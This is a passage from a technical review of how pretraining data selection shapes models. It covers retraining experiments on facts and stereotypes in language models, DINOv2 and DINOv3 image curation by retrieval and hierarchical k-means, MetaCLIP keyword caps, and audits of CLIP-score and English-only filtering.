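*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating a source text helped up to about 20 exposures and then hurt, while paraphrasing it extended the improvement to about 40. But paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it slightly harmed those with 1 billion. A result from a model with 68 million parameters could therefore change, or even reverse, at the sizes that developers use.

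### Editing real text and training again

Researchers can also test whether a model learns something from particular passages by editing those passages in a real corpus and retraining. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints saved during training. They started from an early checkpoint, edited the next batch of documents, trained on it, and compared the result with a model trained from the same checkpoint on the original batch.

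They first targeted facts that the model had learned during that batch, such as Paris being the capital of France. Replacing every document that mentioned both names in a fact affected at most 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name affected 17% to 44% of the batch and eliminated the learning. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

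The model was evidently learning about Paris and France partly from documents that mentioned only one of them. Earlier batches can't fully explain what survived the milder edit, because they were the same in both experiments. But each experiment covered only 150 or 500 training steps, so neither shows what removing the documents from an entire training run would do.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, which avoids that problem. In one experiment they removed the Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact and, if either half was fairly rare, all sentences that mentioned that half. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model failed on 261 facts that the full model had learned, so it must have learned roughly 160 that the full model had not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing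 one answer makes competing answers more likely. With "Warsaw" gone from the text, for example, the model can become more likely to name "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A filter aimed at one member of a category can therefore change a model's answers about the other members.

Grammar depended much more on direct examples. English speakers accept "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". After the researchers removed sentences that used words like "anymore" correctly, the models' accuracy at telling such pairs apart fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. But Sindlinger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models still handled phrases like "a beautiful five days" after researchers had removed every example, because related constructions remained in the text.

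Models may also learn general knowledge without learning particular facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) suppressed the part of the training signal tied to named entities. The resulting models could recall almost no facts unaided, yet their commonsense reasoning was as good as before or better. As far as commonsense benchmarks can measure, knowing what airplanes are like does not seem to depend on learning facts about particular airplanes.

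### Stereotypes

A stereotype has the same form as "airplanes are fast", and half of LECAT's 100 human-supplied pairs were stereotypes. Confidently extending "valins are poor" to short valins is good generalization, but doing the same with a nationality applies a stereotype to people the model has no other information about. The pair "Japanese" and "hardworking" was among the three lowest-scoring pairs in both Pythia and OLMo 3, so the models adjusted this association poorly to context.

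Bare statements about groups are also vague about how many members they cover. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "birds fly" is true of most birds, "ducks lay eggs" of only some ducks, and "pit bulls attack children" of very few pit bulls, though all three are worded the same way. If LECAT's small-scale result holds for large models, a filter that keeps summary statements about a group and drops its members' own accounts could make stereotypes more rigid, though Mun and colleagues didn't test this.

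Their runs on exceptions also don't show that counterexamples correct stereotypes. The exceptions-only model was trained entirely on text about valins who weren't poor, so it had no stereotype to correct.

Removing explicit stereotypes from pretraining data would probably not be enough to keep models from learning gender associations. *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked nine models to guess a person's gender after a sentence that mentioned a stereotypically gendered concept without linking it directly to the person. Concepts associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the sentence linked the concept directly to the person. A filter that searched for sentences like "women are caring" would miss these indirect associations.

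Changing which words appear together in training text can reduce a model's gender bias, at least partly. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones in documents that mentioned professions for which OLMo 2 showed a gender bias. The retrained models showed a smaller gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences when identifying which of two professions a pronoun referred to.

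Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of text, in which male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the genders swapped, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. A model trained on this larger corpus preferred stereotypical sentences less often than one trained on the original. Duplicating the same number of random sentences slowed learning as much as adding the swapped copies did, but barely reduced the bias, so most of the improvement came from balancing the genders. When a language model rewrote the corpus and randomly swapped references to gender and race, the model trained on the result was even less biased and had slightly better language skills, possibly because the rewriting also varied the wording.

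## Selecting images by resemblance and balancing them

Developers of vision models select unlabelled photographs by resemblance because they can't search them for words, as a researcher balancing gender in a text corpus can search for "he" and "she". A network turns every picture into an embedding. The developers then keep pictures whose embeddings are close to those of pictures they already trust, or spread their selection evenly across the embedding space. Meta used the first method for DINOv2 and both for DINOv3.

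### Building DINOv2's training set

DINOv2 learns from images without labels or captions. Scardecchia (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. A student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student so that its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

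Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, assembled the training set, LVD-142M, in five steps:

1. Seed datasets. They chose about two dozen existing research datasets. The largest was ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), with 14.2 million pictures. Others covered flowers, aircraft, food, landmarks, street scenes and museum pieces.
2. Raw pool. They collected images from crawled web pages, dropped unsafe ones and blurred recognizable faces. This left about 1.2 billion images.
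3. Embedding. A network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, also without labels, turned each image into an embedding. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
4. Copy removal. A copy-detection model grouped near-identical images, and the researchers kept one from each group. They also discarded anything too similar to the pictures in their evaluation datasets. About 744 million images remained.
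5. Retrieval. For each picture in ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, they took the four most similar images in the pool. For each picture in ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class set, they took 32. For smaller seed datasets they divided the pool into 100,000 clusters, drew up to 10,000 images from every cluster that matched more than three seed pictures, and stopped at a million images per dataset.

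Retrieving more than four neighbours still gave good matches by eye, but more of the queries then returned the same pictures.

ImageNet and the images retrieved with it make up 112 million of the 142 million images in LVD-142M, or 79%. The smaller seed datasets brought in far more images per picture. Each ImageNet-22k picture brought in four others, while the 1,020 photographs in the flower dataset brought in a million, nearly a thousand each. The clusters that matched artworks from the Metropolitan Museum contained 62.9 million images, which the limit also cut to a million. The amount of art or flowers in LVD-142M therefore depends mostly on limits the developers set, and very little on how common they are on the web.

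### Curated against uncurated images

To test this selection, Oquab and colleagues trained the same architecture, with about 1.1 billion parameters, on four datasets for the same number of steps. One was an uncurated random sample of 142 million images from the same web source.

| Training images | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 | ADE20k | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
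| Uncurated | 83.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 67.0 | 46.6 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet-22k without the ImageNet-1k classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 66.5 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| LVD-142M | 85.8 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

The first four columns give the accuracy of a linear probe. ImageNet-A contains commonly misclassified photographs of ImageNet classes, iNaturalist contains species of plants and animals, and Places205 contains scenes. ADE20k tests whether a probe can label each part of a picture, and Oxford tests whether the model can find other photographs of the same building.

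Curation raised accuracy by 14.3 points on species (iNaturalist) but by only 0.4 on scenes (Places205). On ADE20k the uncurated images gave the best result, even though ADE20k was one of the seed datasets. Neither iNaturalist nor Places205 was a seed, and Oquab and colleagues take the gains on them as proof that curation also helps with unseen kinds of images. But training on ImageNet-22k alone achieved nearly the whole gain on species with a tenth as many images. ImageNet-22k has thousands of classes of animals and plants, so iNaturalist only partly tests unseen kinds of images.

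The experiment with 1,000 classes removed is the most informative one about categories. A probe still classified images from those classes with 85.3% accuracy, 0.6 points less than when the network had trained on them. This also beat the network trained on uncurated images, which must have included many pictures of the same classes. The probe learned from labelled examples, and ImageNet-22k still contained close relatives of the missing classes. Even so, training on thousands of fine-grained classes seems to have helped the network distinguish classes it had hardly seen, so a model may still learn to recognize a category that is missing from the seeds.

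### Older categories in a model trained without labels

Oquab and colleagues describe measuring similarity with a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which contradicts part of their claim that they "use no pretrained encoders, metadata nor supervision to filter images". Neither that network nor DINOv2 trained on class labels, but researchers built ImageNet by taking nouns from WordNet, a database of kinds and sub-kinds, and gathering pictures for each one. The dataset therefore reflects human decisions about categories, such as giving breeds of dog separate classes.

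These decisions affect DINOv2 in two ways. The seeds determine which kinds of picture the pipeline pulls from the web, and how many of each. The embedding network determines which pictures count as similar. If it was trained on many pictures of birds and very few of circuit boards, a query for one species of finch may return that species, while a query for a particular circuit board may return circuit boards in general. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) similarly objects that the method is described as self-supervised but needs a large labelled dataset for matching.

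The choice of seeds also reflects the tests that vision researchers use. At least ten of the 12 datasets in DINOv2's fine-grained classification test were also seeds. Removing near-copies of test images stops the model from memorizing the answers, but the training set still contains a million images chosen for resembling the aircraft benchmark and another million for resembling the pet benchmark. A high score on those tests is weak evidence that the model handles kinds of objects that have no benchmark well.

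Baharoon, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that LVD-142M probably contains almost no medical scans, because the seeds were everyday photographs, which look nothing like scans. They tested DINOv2 on nine public sets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. It classified disease better than the other models trained without labels and those trained on captions, and it was competitive with models trained on ImageNet's labels. It also did well at outlining organs.

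So DINOv2's embeddings contained information that separates diseased from healthy tissue, although the model had probably never seen a scan. This fits the result for the 1,000 missing ImageNet classes. But the competing models had also trained on general images, so the comparison can't show how much better DINOv2 would have been if it had also trained on scans. Baharoon and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled scans for each disease task, so their results bear only on the probe test and don't show whether DINOv2 could sort unlabelled scans by disease.

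DINOv2 is also worse at recognizing ordinary objects from poorer households. Oquab and colleagues tested it on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from 54 countries. It recognized 89.7% of the items in Europe and 74.0% in Africa, and 90.5% in high-income homes against 67.4% in low-income ones. The seeds aren't responsible for all of this, since SEERv2, an earlier model trained on a billion uncurated and geographically diverse images, had larger gaps of 19.7 points between Europe and Africa and 26.9 between rich and poor. The two models differ in much more than their data, so this comparison doesn't show that curation narrowed the gaps.

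### Balancing by repeated clustering

Retrieval can only add more images of the kinds that the developers thought to include. In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) proposed hierarchical k-means, a method that needs no seed images and is meant to even out the kinds of image already in the pool.

Ordinary k-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings so that images lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. The images nearest to each centre form a cluster. Common things get more clusters, so taking the same number of images from every cluster still leaves the dataset weighted towards them.

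A simplified example shows why. Suppose that an embedding is a single number, so every image is a point on a line. A million dog photographs are spread evenly over one stretch of the line, and a thousand newt photographs over another stretch of the same length. If a stretch of length *L* holds *n* images and *m* centres, each cluster is *L/m* wide, and the squared distances between images and centres add up to

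$$E = \frac{nL^2}{12\,m^2}$$

K-means makes the total for dogs and newts as small as it can with a fixed number of centres. At the best division, one more centre would reduce the error by the same amount on either stretch, which gives

$$m \propto n^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

There are 1,000 times as many dogs, so they get ten times as many clusters. This is much more even than the raw data, but dogs still dominate.

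Hierarchical k-means then clusters the centres. Each centre now counts once, whether it stands for 1,000 dogs or ten newts, so the second round starts from a ratio of 10 to 1 and takes the cube root again:

| | Dogs | Newts | Newts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Clusters after one round | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Clusters after two rounds | 43 | 20 | 32% |
| Clusters after three rounds | 9 | 7 | 44% |

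Real embeddings have many dimensions, which slows the flattening. For data in *d* dimensions, the power of 1/3 becomes *d*/(*d* + 2). With ten dimensions, one round reduces a ratio of 1,000 to 1 only to 316 to 1, and five rounds to about 16 to 1. The full algorithm therefore also repeats the clustering within each level, using a more even sample each time. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater recordings selected in this way, used four levels with ten repeats.

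The last step is to draw the sample from the top down. The algorithm divides the target size among the largest groups, then divides each group's share among its subgroups, and so on. Some groups are too small to fill their share. As *MarineSet* explains, the algorithm looks for a limit *n* per cluster that brings the total as close as possible to the target *N*:

$$\min_n \left|\,N - \sum_j \min(n, s_j)\right|$$

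where *s_j* is the size of cluster *j*. With clusters of 500, 60 and 10 images and a target of 100, the limit is 45. The sample then contains 45, 45 and 10 images.

The sampling raises the share of rare concepts by discarding more of everything else, not by adding new images of them, although *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the effect as upsampling. In the dog and newt example, a developer who wanted 16,000 images would use all 1,000 newt images and fill the rest of the set with 15,000 dog images, so newts would make up 6% of it instead of 44%.

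Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, had this problem with tissue images. Their smallest top-level clusters ran out of images, so every sample larger than 1% of the data was significantly imbalanced. A sample balanced at one level of the hierarchy was also almost as unbalanced as possible at the other level they checked. Dense regions contain more subclusters, so when each broad cluster gets an equal share of the sample, each subcluster in a dense region gets a small share.

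A dataset is therefore balanced only with respect to a particular set of categories, and the developer has to choose which level of the hierarchy to balance. They can give equal shares to flowers and toys, or to every species of flower and every type of toy, but usually not both.

Vo and colleagues used clustering to curate web images, satellite images and text. Models trained on the resulting datasets had better features than models trained on the uncurated data, and were as good as or better than models trained on manually curated data.

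### Capping matches to a word list

For images with captions, developers can balance by words instead. OpenAI never released the data behind CLIP, and *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) attempts to reconstruct how the company selected it. The resulting method, MetaCLIP, starts with about 500,000 words and phrases from WordNet and Wikipedia. It keeps an image only if the caption contains at least one of these entries, then limits the number of images per entry. For a dataset of 400 million pairs, the limit *t* is 20,000. An entry with *M* matches keeps each of them with probability

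$$\min\left(1, \frac{t}{M}\right)$$

Suppose "dog" matches two million captions and "theremin" matches 5,000. The sampling keeps 1% of the dog captions and all the theremin captions, so the ratio falls from 400 to 1 to 4 to 1. A caption that mentions both is always kept, because a pair stays if any one of its entries selects it. Common things therefore keep more examples than the limit suggests, often alongside rare things.

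*Demystifying CLIP Data* reports how each step changed accuracy on ImageNet, where the model must match a picture to the name of its class:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random web pairs, all languages (about 1.1 billion) | 54.1% |
| English pairs only (400 million) | 57.4% |
| Pairs that match the word list (400 million) | 60.8% |
| Matched pairs with the limit per entry (400 million) | 65.5% |

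Balancing added 4.7 points, more than either of the other steps. The test favours the method, though, because ImageNet's class names are WordNet entries. The gain is good evidence that balancing over a list helps with the things on that list.

*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) interprets this resampling as one step of an iterative procedure that would bring the keywords closer to an even distribution. After one step the keywords are still uneven, much as clusters are after one round of k-means.

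A word list makes the categories visible. Anyone can check whether "theremin" is on it, whereas nobody has named the 200 million smallest clusters used to curate DINOv3's training data. But words are an imprecise way to select images. Images of the bird and the machine called "crane" count toward the same limit, and things that people photograph without naming are left out.

The original method also discards every caption that isn't in English. MetaCLIP 2, its 2025 successor, matches captions in more than 300 languages against lists in the same languages. It sets a separate limit for each language so that rare entries supply about the same proportion of matches in all of them. If a single limit of 20,000 applied to every language, it would have no effect on "dog" in a smaller language where the word had only 15,000 matches, and that language's most common subjects would still crowd out the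 rare ones.

### DINOv3 combines the methods

In August 2025 Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the approach up to a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their raw pool was about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which had already passed the platform's content moderation. They made three kinds of training data from it and from existing datasets:

- Clustered images. They embedded the pool with DINOv2 and clustered it in five levels, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top. Balanced sampling kept 1,689 million images, about 10% of the pool. They named this set LVD-1689M.
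- Retrieved images. They pulled out images similar to those in selected seed datasets, as for DINOv2, but the description of the data doesn't name these seeds.
- Existing datasets. They added ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-22k and a collection of street scenes without changes.

In 10% of training steps, the model trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the remaining steps mixed all the other data. The main training phase lasted a million steps of 4,096 images each, so about 410 million of the images shown came from ImageNet-1k. That dataset has only 1.28 million images, so the model trained on each one around 320 times, compared with about twice at most for each clustered image. This weighting matters more than most filters, because ImageNet-1k would be less than a thousandth of the data if every image were used equally often.

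Siméoni and colleagues compared the methods by training a model on each dataset for 200,000 steps:

| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustered | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

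ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects taken from unusual angles and in unusual places. The Paris benchmark tests whether the model can find other photographs of a given landmark.

The benefit depends heavily on the test. Retrieval raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 70.1% to 86.0% but on ObjectNet only from 70.3% to 70.7%, probably because Instagram has plenty of photographs of chairs and frying pans but relatively few of any particular beetle species. Curation can correct that shortage, but it helps less with ObjectNet, where the difficulty is usually the angle or the background. Adding images that resemble ordinary benchmark photographs won't help a model much in recognizing a chair lying on its side. Clustering did slightly better on ObjectNet, gaining 2.0 points, perhaps because it also keeps unusual photographs that resemble no seed image.

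The two ImageNet columns suggest how seeds affect a model's categories. A linear probe can use any direction in the embeddings that separates two classes, while the nearest-neighbour test depends on which images already lie close together. Clustering improved the probe's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by 0.7, so it made the classes slightly easier to separate without bringing their members closer together. Retrieval improved the probe's accuracy by 1.9 points and nearest-neighbour accuracy by 3.9. If ImageNet was among the seeds, as it was for DINOv2, retrieval probably arranged the embeddings more closely along ImageNet's class boundaries.

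Because Siméoni and colleagues don't name the seeds, DINOv2's list is the best available guide to which of these tests overlap with them:

| Test | Part of DINOv2's training data or seeds? |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | Yes, with 32 images retrieved for each picture |
| ObjectNet | Not listed |
| iNaturalist 2021 | No, but ImageNet-22k has many species |
| Paris | Yes, with a million images retrieved |

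Seeds don't fully explain the results. If they did, retrieval should have had its greatest advantage on ImageNet and Paris, but clustering did better on Paris, at 85.2 against 82.7, without using any landmark seeds. Most of the improvement over raw data on that test must come from more varied images of buildings, which clustering can provide by itself. The full mixture was best on every test, but it included ImageNet-1k, so its ImageNet scores don't measure the benefit of selecting web images.

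### "All visual concepts", as another model sees them

Siméoni and colleagues write that their clustered dataset guarantees "a balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web". This is too strong even if the clustering works perfectly, because the pool came from Instagram rather than the whole web, and no sampling method can recover what people don't post there or what moderators remove. A more fundamental problem is that the images were clustered by their DINOv2 embeddings, so DINOv2 determined what counted as a concept.

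The dog and newt example assumed that the two kinds take up equally long stretches of the line. More generally, if a kind has *n* images spread over a length *L*, its number of clusters after one round is proportional to *n*^(1/3) *L*^(2/3). Each further round lowers the power of *n* and raises the power of *L*. After many rounds, the number of images no longer matters, and each kind's share is proportional to the space it takes up in the embedding. If dogs take up ten times as much space as newts in DINOv2's embedding, a perfectly flattened dataset still has ten times as many dogs.

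The space a kind of image takes up depends on how finely the embedding model distinguishes its members. DINOv2 was trained on many images of ImageNet's animals and almost no medical scans, so it may place scans of many different diseases in one small region. Those scans would then share a few clusters, while differences between dog breeds would produce dozens. Hierarchical k-means replaces the imbalance caused by how often people post something with whatever imbalance exists in the embedding model, which is probably an improvement for most purposes.

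Several generations of models have now been trained on images selected with the help of earlier models. A network trained on ImageNet-22k chose the images for DINOv2, which then defined the clusters for DINOv3. *SigLino* (Chaybouti, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) used DINOv3 to cluster 2.3 billion images from two public collections, DFN and LAION, whose makers had already filtered them with other models. Balanced sampling then produced OpenLVD200M, a dataset of 200 million images. LingBot-Vision also relied on seed datasets.

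Chaybouti and colleagues compared OpenLVD200M with a random sample of the same size. Training on the curated images raised average accuracy at matching pictures to class names from 75.0% to 79.1%. By far the largest gain was on types of aircraft, from 53.2% to 71.8%, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points on bird species and 3.2 on ImageNet. In one of the model's two outputs, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on flowers but fell very slightly on food and on a set of common objects. As with DINOv3, balancing mainly helped with fine distinctions among things that are rare in the raw data.

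But this experiment can't show whether DINOv3's categories are the right ones to balance. SigLino learns by imitating two existing models, one of which is DINOv3. A sample spread evenly over DINOv3's embeddings is bound to be good for learning to reproduce those embeddings. If DINOv3 has merged two kinds of object, SigLino will probably merge them too, and its training set will contain few examples that could correct the mistake.

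Developers can avoid borrowing categories by training the embedding model on their own data. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) did this for 3.2 million images of ice crystals, although it suggests that a model trained on ImageNet would also work if it performed reasonably well on them. *Scalable Data Balancing for Unlabeled Satellite Imagery* (2021) trained a model on unbalanced satellite images, clustered the images with that model, drew a balanced sample, trained a new model on the sample and clustered again. Each round improved the embeddings, which improved the next set of clusters. In one test the final model was 90% accurate, compared with 40% for a baseline that had 2.5 times as many training images.

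Such a loop still starts from the unbalanced data, so a kind of image too rare for the first model to separate may never get its own cluster. To test how much the choice of embedding model matters, researchers could cluster the same pool with two models trained on very different images, train a new model on each resulting selection, and compare how the new models group images. The comparisons for DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLino all change the selection method or the source of the images, so none of them isolates the effect of the embedding model.

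This shared ancestry also complicates the evidence that models converge on the same representation of the world. If DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLino group photographs in similar ways, one reason may be that each model was used to select training images for the next or to train it.

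## Filtering image and caption pairs

When images come with captions, developers can check whether each image matches its own text instead of comparing it with a seed dataset. They usually do this with CLIP, which learns to place each image near its own caption. The similarity of an image *x* and a text *y* is again the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

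where *f* is CLIP's image network and *g* its text network.

Most captions in web datasets are alt-text, which is often missing or useless. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those with alt-text had uninformative text, such as the word "blank". CLIP filtering selects training data by computing *s* for every pair and discarding the pairs below a threshold. The threshold was 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, a public dataset of English pairs. The dataset is from a collection that developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

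DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters, keeps the 30% of its 12.8 billion pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The minimum score is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. Researchers train the same kind of model on each filter's selection and test it on 38 tasks.

### What a low score means

CLIP can give a pair a low score because the caption is wrong, or because CLIP is bad at matching that kind of picture with text. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) describes telling these cases apart as an unsolved problem. A dataset selected this way therefore reflects the filtering model's weaknesses as well as its abilities.

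Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in its training data. If similarity scores follow the same pattern, a CLIP filter will remove good pairs about rare things more often than good pairs about common ones. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: the kiji, Japan's national bird, and the yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house. Neither would appear among the English pairs that CLIP scores highest.

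Filtering by CLIP score may also remove unusual pictures of common things. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that, among computer-generated pictures of ten everyday classes, those with high CLIP scores were closer to the typical members of each class than to the varied ones. This held when the researchers measured closeness with two other models, so it doesn't come only from CLIP's embeddings.

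Developers choose filtering thresholds that give good benchmark scores, so the choice of benchmark affects which pairs they keep. In one DataComp experiment, *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) kept the quarter of the pairs with the most informative captions. ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the average over all 38 tasks hardly changed.

### The DataComp audit

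Hong and colleagues applied CLIP filtering to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's pool and compared the data before and after. The pool has no records of who appears in the pictures, so they inferred this in several ways:

- They searched the captions for words such as "woman", "Muslim" and "lesbian".
- They ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and used its guesses of gender and age for the 11,000 or so images with exactly one face.
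- They compared CLIP's embeddings of those faces with its embeddings of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race, and gave each face the commonest label among its nearest neighbours.
- They used software to detect the language of captions, and inferred regions from web addresses and the locations of servers.

Language made the clearest difference to which pairs were kept. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool, and the filter kept 48% of them. Since it kept 30% of all pairs, the English share rose to about 57% (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30), and the filter kept only about 20% of the pairs in all other languages combined. Less common languages generally had lower retention rates than common ones.

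Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share of these faces fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter keeps a smaller proportion of an already underrepresented group than of better represented groups, which widens the gap. Among young people, however, girls were both more common than boys and more likely to pass the filter, while the reverse was true among people over 20.

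The results for race don't fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. White faces made up 66.8% of the total before filtering but had the second-lowest retention rate, after Asian faces. Black faces had the highest. Underrepresentation before filtering doesn't reliably predict how a CLIP filter will affect a particular group.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" had much lower retention rates than captions with other identity words, possibly because a photograph rarely shows a person's sexual orientation, so CLIP has little to match with the word. The filter also changed which words appeared together. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned women. This could make stereotypes more common in the filtered data even if men and women were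 still mentioned equally often.

Websites from Western countries generally had higher retention rates than others. Language explains much of this gap, because it shrank when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, and some non-Western regions then had high rates. Stock-photo sites had the highest retention rate, 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Their pictures tend to be clear and typical, with captions that describe what they show.

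The inferred attributes are unreliable, which could affect these results. Face-analysis software makes more errors for some groups than for others, and the software used here had only two gender categories. The race labels came from CLIP's own embeddings, and on test photographs they were right for only 65% of Latino women. Conclusions can also depend on the method. Filtering kept 61% of captions that mentioned women, twice the overall average, but female faces passed less often than male ones. Much of that 61% may be due to the search words being English.

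Hong and colleagues also point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of their pictures. Their audit measured only the dataset. They expected models trained on the filtered data to do worse on the excluded groups, but didn't train any.

### English-only against global data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested a language filter by training SigLIP models, which are closely related to CLIP, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs. They trained three models on each of three sources: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and the same global pairs with every caption translated into English. The translated source separates the effect of more varied images from the effect of more languages.

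| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, household items | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE, objects from six regions | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

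Training on translated global data instead of English-only data raised accuracy by 5.6 points on landmarks and 1.4 on Dollar Street, but lowered it by 2.1 on ImageNet and by more than 5 on both COCO tests. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures, so a developer who tested only on them would conclude that removing non-English data improves a model.

The landmark errors show how a model can mistake a missing category for a familiar one. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. On Dollar Street, its accuracy was 29.9% for the poorest households and 62.4% for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

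Pouget and colleagues also tested the models' internal representations by training a linear probe to predict the country where a photograph was taken. With up to 25 training images per country from GeoDE, the probe was right 23.2% of the time for the English-only model and 36.5% for the model trained on translated global data. The two models differed by only one point at naming the objects in GeoDE, so English-only training had little effect on object recognition but left much less information about location in the embedding. Training on the original captions gave almost the same result as training on translations, so the models can't have learned about location just from the languages of the captions, although translated captions can still name places.

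These comparisons select pairs by language, whereas a CLIP filter selects them by how well the image and caption match. Pouget and colleagues also compared the datasets after removing about 60% of the pairs with a similarity filter trained on global data. The translated global set still beat the English-only set by 2.5 points on landmarks and 2.2 on Dollar Street, and trailed it by 0.6 on ImageNet. They trained these models on a tenth as many pairs as the earlier ones.

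### Quality filters at the scale of 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, isolated the effect of the similarity filter more directly. From a raw collection of 100 billion pairs, they made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs chosen by CLIP, and pairs chosen by a classifier they had trained on multilingual web data to recognize matching captions. The first two sets were both English, so any difference between them must come from which English pairs CLIP chose.

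The table gives accuracy after each model had seen 30 billion examples:

| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Dollar Street, household items | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming the country | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

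For the last two rows, the researchers gave each model ten labelled examples per country. CLIP filtering lowered scores on both by about ten points, a much larger drop than on recognizing objects or landmarks. The other filter scored even lower on countries and landmarks but the highest of the three on household items, so a filter can reduce one kind of geographic knowledge while improving another.

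The CLIP filter performed worse relative to the random sample as training increased, though the trend was not perfectly smooth. After a billion examples, the filter led by an average of 3.4 points across the Western tests and trailed by 0.8 across the cultural ones. After 30 billion, it led by 1.1 points on the Western tests and trailed by 5.5 on the cultural ones. A short trial run would therefore make the filter look better than it is. One explanation is that clean, typical pairs help a model learn common things quickly, while rare things take longer to learn and need examples that the filter has removed.

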